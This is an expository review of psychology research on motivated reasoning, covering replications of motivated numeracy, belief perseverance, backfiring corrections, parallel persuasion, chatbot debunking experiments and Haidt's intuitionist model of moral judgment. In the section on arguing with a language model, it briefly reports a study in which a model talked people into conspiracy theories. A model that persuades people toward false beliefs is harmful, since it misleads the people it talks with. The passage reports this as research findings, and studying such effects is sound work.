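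The estimates are less certain than the conclusion. The 20-point difference between 45 and 25 has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true figure could be as low as 4 or as high as 36. The margins in the table are also wide enough that numeracy may have helped a good deal with uncongenial answers.

In a result Kahan and colleagues had not predicted, a person of average politics and numeracy was 26 points more likely to read the handgun figures correctly when the figures showed the ban failing. The researchers suggested that many people on both sides had expected the ban to fail. But if expectations can make people study a table more closely, they might also explain some of the gap between liberals and conservatives, who presumably expected different things.

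### A dispute over samples

Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, reported the first well-known failure to replicate the result. Their participants interpreted tables more accurately when the data suited their politics, but the most numerate were not the most biased. When participants had to consider competing interpretations of the figures before answering, the more numerate were more likely to choose a correct interpretation that contradicted their beliefs.

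Kahan objected that Ballarini and Sloman's sample was too small and too uniform for such a test. The psychologist Mark Brandt (2017), in *Key Insight*, a guest post on Kahan's website, pointed out that they had recruited 66 students, only 1 per cent of whom (one person) were conservative. Students also tend to be fairly similar in numeracy. An experiment cannot show how skill affects liberals and conservatives differently if it includes hardly any conservatives and few people with low skill.

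The statistician Andrew Gelman published the emails between the two sides in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018). Ballarini agreed that differences between the experiments probably explained the different results. Sloman answered that each student had solved several problems, which gave the researchers more data per person, and that the results showed a systematic pattern and not just noise. Brandt explained in a post that giving one student more tables shows more precisely how that student reads them, but doesn't add students with different politics or skill. Gelman sided with Kahan and thought the experiment might have been too noisy to reveal much.

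Kahan and Peters also replied by repeating their own experiment with 1,596 people and found the same pattern. They argued that a proper test needed a large sample with the full range of skill and political outlook found among ordinary Americans. That was a fair criticism of an experiment with 66 students, but other failed replications were harder to dismiss.

In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) gave the same numbers to 746 people, most of them British. In the political version, the figures concerned whether stricter immigration checks made recent immigrants more or less radical. People's values affected how well they read the figures, but the effect was neither stronger nor weaker among the more numerate. The researchers had planned to recruit 1,600 people but ran out of money. They had also asked everyone to spend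 ten minutes researching medicine or immigration policy beforehand, which may have changed how people approached the problem. Their numeracy test was easy, with an average score of 5.4 out of 7, so it could not separate the most skilled people from those who were only competent.

Researchers disagree about how many replication attempts succeeded. Connor and colleagues (2020) listed four successes, including one by Kahan and Peters themselves and one with 504 Australians who read figures about climate change. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) counted only the Australian experiment as an independent success. They listed six failures and three mixed results, among them *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021).

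Part of the confusion over whether motivated numeracy has been replicated is that writers use the term for two different findings. Some use it to mean that people read figures more accurately when the figures suit their views, which appears in many experiments. Others use it to mean that this bias grows with skill, which is a much less common result. Connor and colleagues reported that they had reproduced motivated numeracy, but only in the first, weaker sense.

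### A larger test

Stagnaro and colleagues designed their experiment to address Kahan and Peters's objection. They used AmeriSpeak, a panel whose members are chosen at random from American households, and one of the original researchers confirmed beforehand that it was representative enough. The experiment took place in January 2022 with 2,355 participants, more than twice as many as in the original.

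Each person was assigned one of five issues: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. They gave their position on it, took a nine-question numeracy test and then read a table about cities that had or had not adopted a relevant policy. The table used the same four numbers as Kahan and colleagues had.

People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer was congenial. More numerate people also did better, but numeracy helped about as much with uncongenial answers (estimated effect 0.110) as with congenial ones (0.111). The difference was not statistically significant (p = .94). The results were similar for liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans.

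The results for gun control, the original topic, did not support the original finding. The less numerate half of participants were 19 points more accurate when the answer was congenial, compared with 2 points for the more numerate half. If anything, numeracy seems to have reduced the bias, although the evidence for this was weak (p = .089). If the five groups were equal in size, about 470 people saw the gun control version, slightly fewer than in 2013. The bias appeared to grow with numeracy only on taxation, and that result was not significant either (p = .069).

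This is the best evidence so far on the table experiment, and it counts against the claim that skill makes people more biased. It also doesn't fully support the science comprehension thesis, which predicted that political bias would shrink as skill rose. Across the five issues, bias stayed about the same. More numerate people gave more correct answers, but they were still more likely to be correct when the answer suited their politics. The German findings on political knowledge are consistent with this.

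### Skill and prior belief

Even if the original pattern of greater bias among better reasoners were reliable, it could arise without a desire to reach a particular conclusion. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand suggested in 2021 that skilled people might rely more on their prior beliefs. They may know more about an issue and have better reasons for their views, which would give them more cause to doubt a single study that contradicts them.

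Suppose two liberals both read the handgun table correctly as evidence against the ban, with a likelihood ratio of one third. Before seeing it, the less numerate one thought the probability that the ban works was 0.6, and the more numerate one thought it was 0.9. By Bayes' rule, their estimates should fall to 0.33 and 0.75. If they answer with what they now believe, the less numerate one will say that the ban fails, matching the table, and the more numerate one will say that it works. The experimenters would mark the second answer wrong and might attribute it to motivated reasoning. Her mistake was to report her own belief when they had asked what the figures showed, and she didn't make it because she wanted the ban to work.

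Stagnaro and colleagues tested this explanation too. People were about 6 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer matched their prior belief, and about 8 points more likely when it suited their politics, holding the other factor constant in each case. Neither advantage was larger among the more numerate people in their sample.

*Bayesian or biased?* accounts for prior beliefs differently. In two experiments with 501 and 1,004 Americans, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that each of 16 political statements was true. Half the statements would please Democrats and half would please Republicans. One was that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under Donald Trump. After each rating, participants saw the word "true" or "false", and later they rated all the statements again.

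In the first experiment, participants knew that this signal was right two thirds of the time, so a signal of "true" should have doubled their odds that a statement was true. Someone who had given the statement a 60 per cent chance of being true (odds of 1.5) should have moved to 75 per cent (odds of 3). The researchers could therefore calculate what each participant should believe, given their initial estimate, and measure how far their new estimate was from that.

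Researchers have measured reasoning skill with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers. One question of this kind is what place a runner is in after passing the person in second place. Many people say first, but the answer is second. The test measures how readily people check an answer that comes to mind, although general mental ability also affects the score.

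People with higher scores ended up closer to the correct belief. Score and distance from the benchmark correlated at -.20 in the first experiment and -.18 in the second, though the correlation was weaker when the researchers measured distance as a ratio. If skilled people relied too much on their prior beliefs, they should have updated those beliefs less than Bayes' rule required. In the second experiment, where participants had to judge the signals' reliability themselves, people generally did update too little, but those with higher scores updated more, most clearly when the signal was congenial.

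One result resembles Kahan's, in that high scorers responded more to congenial signals relative to uncongenial ones than low scorers did. But in the first experiment, low scorers had moved too far after uncongenial signals and not far enough after congenial ones, as if biased against their own party. High scorers made less of this mistake and treated the two kinds of signal about equally. Without a benchmark, this difference would look like extra bias among high scorers.

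These experiments do not fully rule out Kahan's view. The statements were partisan, but none concerned an issue as entrenched as gun control, where people may have more to defend. Answering 16 questions in a row may also have helped able participants notice that they ought to be consistent. In the second experiment, the benchmark took each person's own estimate of the signals' reliability as given, although wishful thinking could already have affected that estimate.

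Kahan found in 2013 that better reasoners disagreed more about how trustworthy a piece of information was. He told some participants that people who accept climate change score higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, and told others that sceptics do. Participants rated the test as more valid when told that their own side scored higher, and the difference was greatest among those who had scored well on it themselves. *Bayesian or biased?* reports the same pattern in how accurate people judged individual signals to be. Reflective people may therefore disagree more about whether to trust a source while still learning from it at least as well as others do.

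In a more recent experiment, reported in *Mind over bias*, Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026) asked 504 people in the United Kingdom to rate news messages on political and non-political topics, and collected 4,963 ratings. They tested two forms of cognitive control, cognitive reflection and inhibitory control (the ability to hold back an automatic response). People favoured congenial messages on several topics, including non-political ones, but the links between this bias and cognitive control were probably small. On political topics, more reflective people were more likely to be less biased than to be more biased, the opposite of what Kahan's theory predicts. The results for inhibitory control were inconclusive.

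### What the motivation would do

Philosophers have raised a different objection, which would apply even if skilled people were more divided. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024), in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, examined Kahan and colleagues' explanation of the pattern, in which people start with a shortcut. They stop if it gives a welcome answer, but if the answer is unwelcome, they look at the table again and try to work out the percentages, and numerate people succeed more often. Because the shortcut always gives the wrong answer, numerate people correct their mistakes mainly when the truth suits them.

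Glüer-Pagin and Spectre point out that this involves a motive for reasoning but no bias in the reasoning. The numerate liberal who dislikes her first impression does the same calculation she would do with data about a skin cream, and gets it right. On this account, nobody adjusts the weight of evidence to suit their group, which is how Kahan defines politically motivated reasoning.

Skill could widen the gap without making anyone more motivated. To take some invented figures, suppose everyone does the sum 80 per cent of the time when the shortcut gives an unwelcome answer, but only 20 per cent of the time when it gives a welcome one. When they do the sum, numerate people get it right 90 per cent of the time and less numerate people 40 per cent. Suppose also that anyone who relies on the shortcut gets the wrong answer.

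| Participants | Right when the correct answer is congenial | Right when it is uncongenial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerate | 72% | 18% | 54 points |
| Less numerate | 32% | 8% | 24 points |

Both groups have exactly the same motivation. The gap is larger among the numerate only because they are better at the sum.

Kahan's account also has to explain why numerate people stop at a welcome answer. They often do the calculation in the skin-cream problem, when nothing threatens them, so the absence of a threat can't fully explain why they stop. They also can't be avoiding bad news they have already spotted, because they would have to do the calculation to spot it. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre suggest that people may avoid checking because they fear what they might find, much as someone might choose not to read an opposing newspaper. They argue that this is a motive for not reasoning, rather than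 motivated reasoning in Kahan's sense.

This depends on a narrow definition. Kunda's broader definition also covers how people search for evidence, so someone who checks only the answers she dislikes would clearly be engaged in motivated reasoning, even if all her sums are correct. The objection is stronger against Kahan's use of the result as evidence. He wanted to show that people give evidence the weight that suits their group, but the result cannot show this because the same pattern could arise without anyone doing so.

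Glüer-Pagin and Spectre don't claim to know whether Kahan's account is right, but the experiment by Stagnaro and colleagues gives some reason to doubt it. In the invented example, numeracy adds 40 points when the correct answer is congenial and only 10 when it is uncongenial. In Stagnaro and colleagues' sample, numeracy helped equally in both cases, so skilled people can't have been saving their effort mainly for answers they disliked. A slight tendency to do so would be harder to rule out.

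## What counter-evidence does to beliefs

How people judge a piece of evidence is a separate question from how much it changes their beliefs. Someone may rate a study of handguns too harshly and still change her mind a little because of it, or read it correctly and keep her earlier beliefs.

Suppose a woman believes with probability 0.8 that a handgun ban works, partly because of a study with a likelihood ratio of 3. She then learns that the study's author made up the figures. Her odds should fall from 4 to 4/3, a probability of 0.57. A sound new study against the ban, with a likelihood ratio of 1/3, should have the same effect. If she stays at 0.8, the counter-evidence has not changed her belief. If she drops only to 0.7, she has updated too little, and if she rises to 0.85, she has updated in the wrong direction.

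People can reasonably disagree about how strongly a new study counts for or against a belief, so it is hard to say how much someone should change their mind. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, point out that the standard is much clearer when all the evidence for a belief turns out to be worthless, because the person's confidence should then return to what it was before they saw that evidence.

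### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

A belief often persists after the evidence for it has been discredited. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, ran two experiments with 60 high school girls and 144 female undergraduates. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters told them they had done well or badly, then explained that these results had been assigned at random in advance. Participants understood and accepted this, but those told they had done well still rated their ability higher and expected to do better next time than those told they had done badly. Observers who watched the whole procedure, including the explanation, kept similar mistaken impressions.

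Anderson and colleagues tested whether the same would happen with a theory about the world. In their first experiment, most of the 70 Stanford students read about two firefighters, one successful and one not, and saw how each had answered questions with a risky and a cautious option. For half of these students the successful man was the risk-taker, and for the other half he was the cautious one. Each student then wrote a page explaining the connection. Afterward, the experimenters told two thirds of them that the information was fictitious, that other students had read the opposite, and that nobody running the experiment knew the true relationship.

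Finally, the students estimated what percentage of risky choices successful and unsuccessful firefighters would make. The table gives the first estimate minus the second, so a positive number means the students thought risk-takers do better. A second experiment varied whether its 60 students wrote an explanation.

| Condition | Read that the risk-taker succeeded | Read that the cautious man succeeded | Gap |
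|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, not debriefed | 51.8 | -14.2 | 66.0 |
| First experiment, debriefed | 36.0 | -1.3 | 37.3 |
| Second experiment, not debriefed | 54.0 | -57.4 | 111.4 |
| Second experiment, explained and then debriefed | 39.0 | -35.3 | 74.3 |
| Second experiment, debriefed without explaining | 39.5 | -14.0 | 53.5 |

In the first experiment, ten students who had read no cases estimated the difference at 25.5. Both debriefed groups should have ended up near that figure. But even though the gap between them came entirely from cases about two invented firefighters, more than half of it remained.

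Anderson and colleagues think people keep the causal story they built. Once a student pictures a bold firefighter rescuing someone from a burning house while a cautious one waits outside, she has a reason to expect risk-takers to do well that doesn't depend on the two cases. In the second experiment, students who had written an explanation kept about 67 per cent of the gap, compared with 48 per cent for those who hadn't. That difference could be due to chance on this measure alone, but it was significant when the researchers combined this measure with two others.

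A student might reply that the cases had led her to notice something true about firefighting. Anderson and colleagues accept that one person can reasonably think this. But the experimenters could just as easily have led her to the opposite theory, and the two theories can't both be right.

None of this requires a directional goal. The students had no reason to want risk-takers to be good firefighters, and chance decided which theory each of them formed. Hutmacher and colleagues suggest that motivated reasoning becomes more likely the more an issue matters to a person's identity, and this issue probably mattered very little to Stanford undergraduates. In politics, a directional goal could easily add to the effect, because someone who wants a handgun ban to work will probably think of more reasons why it should.

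Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, repeated the firefighter experiment with 366 people, mostly in the United Kingdom, and also asked for their opinions beforehand. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means no connection, the average rose from 4.26 to 5.55 after the false information and fell only to 5.10 after the retraction, so about 65 per cent of the shift remained. Some of those whose opinions had persisted then read arguments for the opposite theory, and their average dropped from 5.40 to 3.87, slightly below where it had begun. This drop is consistent with a rival explanation displacing the first, although one-sided arguments might have lowered the rating anyway.

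Psychologists have also found that news reports can keep influencing people after a retraction. *Does truth matter to voters?*, an Australian study of corrections, describes an experiment in which people read that police suspected Aboriginal Australians of robbing a liquor store, and later that police no longer did. When the researchers asked why the shop owner had trouble understanding the robbers, some people suggested that they were speaking an Aboriginal language, even though most participants remembered the retraction. *Did he or didn't he?* reports that this influence is robust for events, but that findings are mixed for impressions of people. One possible reason is that events tend to have clear causes, so a retraction leaves a gap in the explanation.

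Researchers who show people false claims usually tell them at the end that the claims were false. In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) tested whether this reverses the effect. Misinformation about Covid vaccines raised hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points among people who were not debriefed before answering, and by 8.4 points among those who first received a standard debriefing. The difference was not statistically significant, so the debriefing may have had no effect. Standard debriefings worked better on myths with no political content, such as the claim that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

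A fuller debriefing, which gave people a fact-check and made them confirm that the content was false, improved accuracy by more than two points on a seven-point scale. People who have just confirmed that a claim is false may be reluctant to endorse it a minute later, so some of the improvement could be politeness. But in *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) followed up with 1,547 people a week after a detailed debriefing about invented Covid stories and found that false beliefs had declined. Ross and colleagues had also largely eliminated people's mistaken views of their own ability by explaining how such beliefs persist. Belief perseverance seems common after a bare retraction and much less common after a proper explanation.

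### Corrections that backfired

In 1944, Paul Lazarsfeld and two colleagues noted in passing that some voters who resented campaign messages had moved in the opposite direction from the one intended, and called these cases boomerangs. The idea became famous much later through Nyhan and Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2008, published in a journal in 2010), which named it the backfire effect.

In the first experiment, in 2005, 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a news article about a speech in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war. Some versions added that an official report had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction and no active programme to make them. The students then said how far they agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons just before the invasion, but had managed to hide or destroy them. The correction made very liberal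 students more likely to disagree, but it raised the estimated chance that conservatives would answer "somewhat agree" from 30 to 52 per cent.

Nyhan and Reifler repeated the experiment in 2006 with 196 students, using a simpler article and question. This time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the US invasion. It still seemed to backfire among conservatives who considered Iraq the most important problem facing the United States, but only eight students right of centre gave that answer.

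A correction about taxes also backfired. After conservatives read that government revenue had fallen as a share of the economy, the chance that they would somewhat agree that Bush's tax cuts had increased revenue rose from 35 to 48 per cent. A correction about stem cell research challenged a belief the researchers expected liberals to hold. It had no clear effect on liberals and did not backfire.

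Nyhan and Reifler tested whether distrust of the news source explained the result by attributing the 2006 articles to either the *New York Times* or Fox News. The source made no significant difference, but the sample included so few conservatives that they could have detected only a large one.

The wording of the corrections may have mattered more. A conservative could accept that nobody had found weapons and still think Saddam Hussein had hidden them. Similarly, tax revenue can fall as a share of the economy while rising in dollars. This would explain why a correction failed to persuade, but not why it strengthened the belief. Only about 30 students in the first experiment were right of centre, and results from a group that small often fail to replicate.

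### The search for more backfires

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, American political scientists, looked for this backfire effect on a much larger scale. They showed people misleading statements by politicians of both parties, with or without a correction. Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, reported their early results from 8,100 people and 36 topics. Corrections backfired on only one topic, the Iraqi weapons. If corrections had no effect, about one test in 40 would still show a significant backfire by chance, so one in 36 is unremarkable. Still, it was the same topic as in 2005, and something about that topic or its wording may have provoked people.

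*The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017) covered more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, and concluded that no correction had triggered a backfire. According to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved accuracy on 85 per cent of issues among liberals, 96 per cent among moderates and 83 per cent among conservatives. Liberals and conservatives, who had a side to defend, responded to corrections on slightly fewer issues than moderates, but on most issues they accepted at least part of what they read.

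Most other attempts to find a backfire effect have also failed. *Processing political misinformation*, which tested corrections of Donald Trump's claims, found no backfire in two experiments. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* reports a failure to reproduce an earlier backfire over vaccines, and notes that researchers have linked backfire findings to the use of a single survey question, which is often an unreliable measure. But Nyhan and colleagues found in 2014 that correcting a myth about vaccines made people who were already wary of them less willing to vaccinate, and they found the same effect the following year. That result concerns people's intentions, though, and someone can give up a false belief about a vaccine while becoming more determined to avoid it.

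In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) writes that backfire effects are extremely rare in practice. He complains that journalists and researchers had made far too much of the 2010 article he co-wrote, which found them in only two of five experiments. Corrections usually make beliefs somewhat more accurate, though the improvement is smaller for real political issues, and the tendency to publish successful studies may exaggerate it.

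### Opposed groups move together

A correction usually targets one false claim, while research on attitude polarization concerns a broader body of evidence, such as the mixed studies of capital punishment that Lord, Ross and Lepper used in 1979. Guess and Coppock ran three experiments in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* to test whether evidence against people's views moves them further from what the evidence supports.

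Guess and Coppock ran the first of their three experiments in June 2016, less than three weeks after a gunman killed dozens of people at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida. They expected feelings about guns to be strong, which should have made backlash more likely. A nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans had already said whether they supported stricter gun laws. Some then saw graphs, supposedly from an academic article, linking gun control to fewer gun deaths and assaults. Others saw graphs showing the opposite, and the rest saw no graphs. The researchers found no backlash among either supporters or opponents, and none in their other two experiments.

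The average opinion can move towards the evidence even when some people move away from it. Suppose that 80 of 100 opponents move one point towards the evidence and 20 move one point away. The average shift is 0.6 points towards it, which looks like ordinary persuasion. Guess and Coppock therefore also compared how spread out the answers were with and without the evidence, because people moving in opposite directions should normally widen the spread. The spread was about the same in both cases. In the example above, if the original standard deviation was 2 points, it would rise only to about 2.15. The check could therefore miss a minority of this size, though it would be more likely to detect a large number of people moving sharply away from the evidence.

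Coppock later brought together original experiments, replications and reanalyses in *Persuasion in Parallel*. Opposed groups usually moved towards the evidence by similar amounts, so they disagreed about as much afterwards as before.

This is compatible with the finding that people rate evidence against their views as weaker. For example, a supporter of a handgun ban might put the chance that it works at 0.8, and an opponent might put it at 0.2. Each gives a study that supports their view its full strength, a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of its conclusion, but gives a study that contradicts their view a ratio of only 2.

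| Evidence read | Supporter, starting at 0.80 | Opponent, starting at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| One study for the ban | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| One study against the ban | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Both studies | 0.86 | 0.14 |

Both readers are biased, yet one study for the ban raises the supporter's belief by 12 points and the opponent's by 13, and one study against it lowers them by similar amounts. An experimenter who showed each person a single study would report parallel movement and miss the bias. After the study for the ban, the opponent's belief should have risen much further, to 0.43.

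After both studies, each reader has moved 6 points further toward their own side. This is attitude polarization, but researchers could easily miss a shift this small in an experiment of ordinary size. That may partly explain why some researchers who gave people arguments from both sides, such as Taber and Lodge, found polarization while others did not. People's political attitudes are not probabilities, so the example shows only what is possible. Still, the rarity of backfire is poor evidence against motivated reasoning in general, because a wish can greatly reduce the effect of unwelcome evidence without reversing it.

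### Where the movement stops

People may accept a fact without changing their opinion of a policy. In Guess and Coppock's gun control experiment, people who saw evidence against gun control averaged 0.62 on the measure of belief, compared with 0.69 for those who saw no evidence. The two groups' attitudes to gun policy hardly differed, averaging 0.00 and -0.03 respectively on a separate index.

Nyhan and Reifler describe an earlier pair of experiments on welfare by James Kuklinski and colleagues (2000). In the first, a telephone survey in Illinois, giving people facts about welfare did not change their opinions about it. In the second, students estimated how much of the national budget went to welfare and said how much should. Some were then told the true figure, which did change their opinions. The students could hardly avoid comparing the figure with what they had just said, whereas the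 people on the telephone had to work out for themselves what the facts implied.

Correcting a candidate's false claim can also leave voters' opinions of the candidate largely unchanged. Nyhan and Reifler worked with Wood and Porter to test a correction of a claim Trump had made about crime. People's beliefs about crime became more accurate whichever candidate they supported, but their opinion of Trump did not change much. This is not necessarily bias, since a voter can learn that a candidate was wrong about crime and still prefer that candidate on taxes, abortion and judges. Nyhan notes that the findings on opinions vary, and researchers don't yet know on which issues correcting a fact changes people's opinions.

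The effects of a correction often fade. Nyhan reports that they sometimes last for weeks, but that people tend to drift back to what they thought before or to what suits their side. In April 2011, President Obama released his full birth certificate in response to claims that he was born abroad. The share of Americans who believed he was born in the United States rose, but by 2012 it had returned to its earlier level. People may have forgotten the certificate, or politicians and broadcasters they trusted may have kept repeating the rumour. Nyhan thinks the repetition matters a great deal, because people hear falsehoods that fit their views far more often than corrections.

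Most people who need a correction never see it. In the weeks before the 2016 election, only 3 per cent of those who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. Even if the fact-check persuaded half of its readers, only 15 in every thousand people who had read the article would change their minds. In a 2015 poll, 42 per cent of Americans still thought that troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Experiments in which everybody reads the correction suggest that many of these people would have revised their belief somewhat if they had read one, so the figure does not prove that they were stubborn.

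### Arguing with a language model

Every reader of a fact-check gets the same text, whatever their reasons for believing the claim. Someone arguing with them in person can ask for those reasons and respond to them, but holding such conversations with thousands of people is hard. Since 2024, researchers have done this with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had people talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they believed, and found that the conversation durably reduced their belief. The result is striking because such beliefs have a reputation for resisting all evidence, and the effects of many other corrections fade quickly. If people maintain a belief through explanations they have built for it, a conversation that addresses each explanation should work better than a bare denial.

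*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) summarises several later experiments. Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations also reduced conspiracy beliefs when people thought they were talking to a human, so respect for a machine can't be the whole explanation. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) used dialogues to change how people intended to vote, which ordinary fact-checks seldom do. Costello and colleagues (2026) then showed that a language model can also talk people into conspiracy theories. The method can therefore work even when the persuader is wrong, and a change of mind in one of these experiments is not in itself a sign of good reasoning. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) attributed much of the effect to the amount of information the model supplies.

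DiGiuseppe and Robison tested what happens when people think ChatGPT is on the other side. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view without making anything up.

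Beforehand, a quarter of the participants read that the model's training data leaned towards the other party. Another quarter read this along with facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes ChatGPT. They also saw a photograph of him with Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, whichever the participant was more likely to dislike. A third group saw a general warning that such systems can be biased, and the fourth saw nothing.

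| Information before the conversation | Average fall in agreement, on a scale from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| Training data favours the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, with details about Altman | 0.86 |

The stronger warning reduced persuasion by 28 per cent, with a margin of 16 to 40 per cent. Without a warning, 34 per cent of people abandoned the belief or switched to the economists' side, compared with 22 per cent after the stronger warning. The general warning made no detectable difference.

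The true reduction in persuasion may be somewhat larger than 28 per cent. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who had just expressed at least moderate agreement with a mistaken statement, and some of them would probably have given a milder answer the second time without any conversation. We can't tell from the experiment how many, because it had no group without a conversation. If this effect accounted for 0.2 points of the fall in each group, persuasion dropped from 1.00 to 0.66, or by 34 per cent.

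People who had read the stronger message wrote more and argued back more than the others, and were no more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison see this as a sign of directional motivated reasoning, and it resembles the disconfirmation bias that Edwards and Smith found in the 1990s. But an honest loss of trust explains the results at least as well, because a person who wanted only the truth would also question a source more closely after learning that it might be slanted. If loyalty were responsible, the message should have had the most effect on strong partisans and on people who intensely disliked the other party, but the researchers found no clear sign of either.

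## How people construct reasons for what they already hold

In most experiments on motivated reasoning, people evaluate an argument or a study they are given. In an ordinary dispute they also have to produce arguments, and these may have little to do with how they reached their view. A man may oppose a handgun ban because he grew up around guns and likes the people who own them, yet cite crime figures when a colleague asks him why. Psychologists call this rationalization, which means constructing reasons for a conclusion reached on other grounds.

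### Verdict first, reasons afterwards

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) argued that moral judgement normally begins with what he calls a moral intuition. A person hears about an act and immediately feels that it is right or wrong, without noticing any steps that led to the feeling. Slow, deliberate reasoning begins only when someone asks for a justification, and the person then reasons like a lawyer building a case rather than a judge seeking the truth.

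Jonathan Haidt's best-known example is a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college who have sex once while travelling together. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people say immediately that this was wrong. They mention inbreeding or emotional damage, and then remember that the story rules both out. Many end up saying that they can't explain it but just know it was wrong. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding. People keep their judgment after losing their reasons for it, which suggests that those reasons didn't produce the judgment.

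Haidt also drew on interviews about acts that offend people but harm nobody, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. In one study, most of the Americans and Brazilians condemned such acts even though they agreed that no one was hurt. Whether watching an act would bother them predicted their verdicts better than their statements about harm did. In later interviews about sexual morality, Haidt and a student found that conservatives were dumbfounded more often than liberals. The gap was largest on homosexuality, which was then an active political issue, and much smaller on incest.

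People also misreport the causes of what they have just done. In a 1966 experiment, researchers gave some participants a fake pill before giving them electric shocks, and said the pill caused a pounding heart and similar symptoms. These participants put up with four times as much shock as the others, apparently because they blamed the pill for what they felt. Only a quarter of them said they had thought about the pill. The rest came up with other explanations, such as having got used to shocks while building radios as a teenager.

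People who think that life begins at conception usually oppose abortion, and earlier researchers assumed that the belief causes the opposition. Haidt points out that people who already feel abortion is wrong might adopt the belief to justify the feeling. The correlation would be the same in either case, so it doesn't show whether the belief or the feeling came first.

Haidt still thought that reasons can change other people's intuitions by making them see an issue differently, and that imagining oneself in another person's position may change one's own. He thought people can also reason their way to a new judgment alone, but that this is rare outside philosophy and likely only when the first intuition is weak. He presented his model as a plausible alternative to the standard view, and as a description of how people make judgments rather than how they should make them.

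### Whether people really lack reasons

In the original dumbfounding experiment, 20 per cent of participants approved of what Julie and Mark did. Approval rose to 32 per cent after an interviewer rebutted the others' reasons. Haidt thought the remaining 68 per cent were holding on to a verdict without support. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that most people don't believe the story's claim that nothing bad will come of it.

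They interviewed 21 students who disapproved. Seventeen gave at least one reason that a happy ending can't rebut, for example that the act could have done harm, just as driving drunk is wrong even if the driver gets home safely. The interviewer then insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur. Fifteen of the 17 withdrew at least one of these reasons, and 13 said they had none. But all 21 doubted that the siblings would escape bad consequences. Most of those who had withdrawn reasons later explained that they had felt pressured or thought the interviewer wanted them to assume there was no harm.

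In another study, Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students three times over a semester. Only 14 both believed that the siblings came to no harm and held that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it hurts someone. Ten approved of the act, as their principle required. When the researchers interviewed the other four, one changed her verdict, one gave up the principle, one said he had only meant to report society's view, and one still condemned the act without giving a reason. Royzman and colleagues give the rate of dumbfounding as 1 in 53. A rate of 1 in 14 is perhaps fairer, since the other 39 students had a reason available, but both are far below 68 per cent.

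Haidt could reply that people doubt the story's happy ending because they have already condemned the act. Royzman and colleagues asked participants about harm four weeks after asking for their verdict, so the strong link between the answers doesn't show which judgment came first. They also found that disgust no longer predicted disapproval once they accounted for doubts about harm. This weakens the idea that revulsion drives the verdict, though a moral intuition need not involve disgust.

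McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Just wrong?* that the original study had only 30 participants and never appeared in a journal. In their own study, they counted people as dumbfounded only if they chose the answer that an act was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. About half of the 42 Chinese students and half of the 181 Indians did so for at least one of four stories. The rates were 17 and 18 per cent for the story of the siblings, but 21 and 26 per cent for pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people, an act that is easy to argue against. Some dumbfounding may therefore be ordinary trouble putting a reason into words. McHugh and colleagues suggest that people learn to classify acts as wrong through repetition, and have no reasons ready for taboos because people rarely discuss them.

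Quick verdicts may also rest on earlier reasoning. In *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?*, a critique of Haidt's model, Fine argues that a judgement can become automatic after someone has thought it through. A woman who worked out her view of the death penalty at twenty may react instantly at forty. Deliberate thought can also change verdicts on the spot. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments with 917 people in total. Participants told to think about reasons were more likely than those told to trust their intuitions to oppose harmful actions and support actions that prevented harm. There is good evidence that people often find their reasons after reaching a verdict, but Haidt's stronger claim, that private reasoning rarely causes a verdict, is much less secure.

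### Reasoning for an audience

If reasoning mostly defends conclusions, it is odd that humans evolved it. Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, propose that it evolved for arguing with other people. Listeners gain a lot from what others tell them but risk being misled, so they check how far they trust the speaker and whether the claim fits what they already believe. A speaker who can't rely on trust can instead start from premises her listeners accept and show that her conclusion follows. Listeners then accept good arguments and reject bad ones, which benefits both sides.

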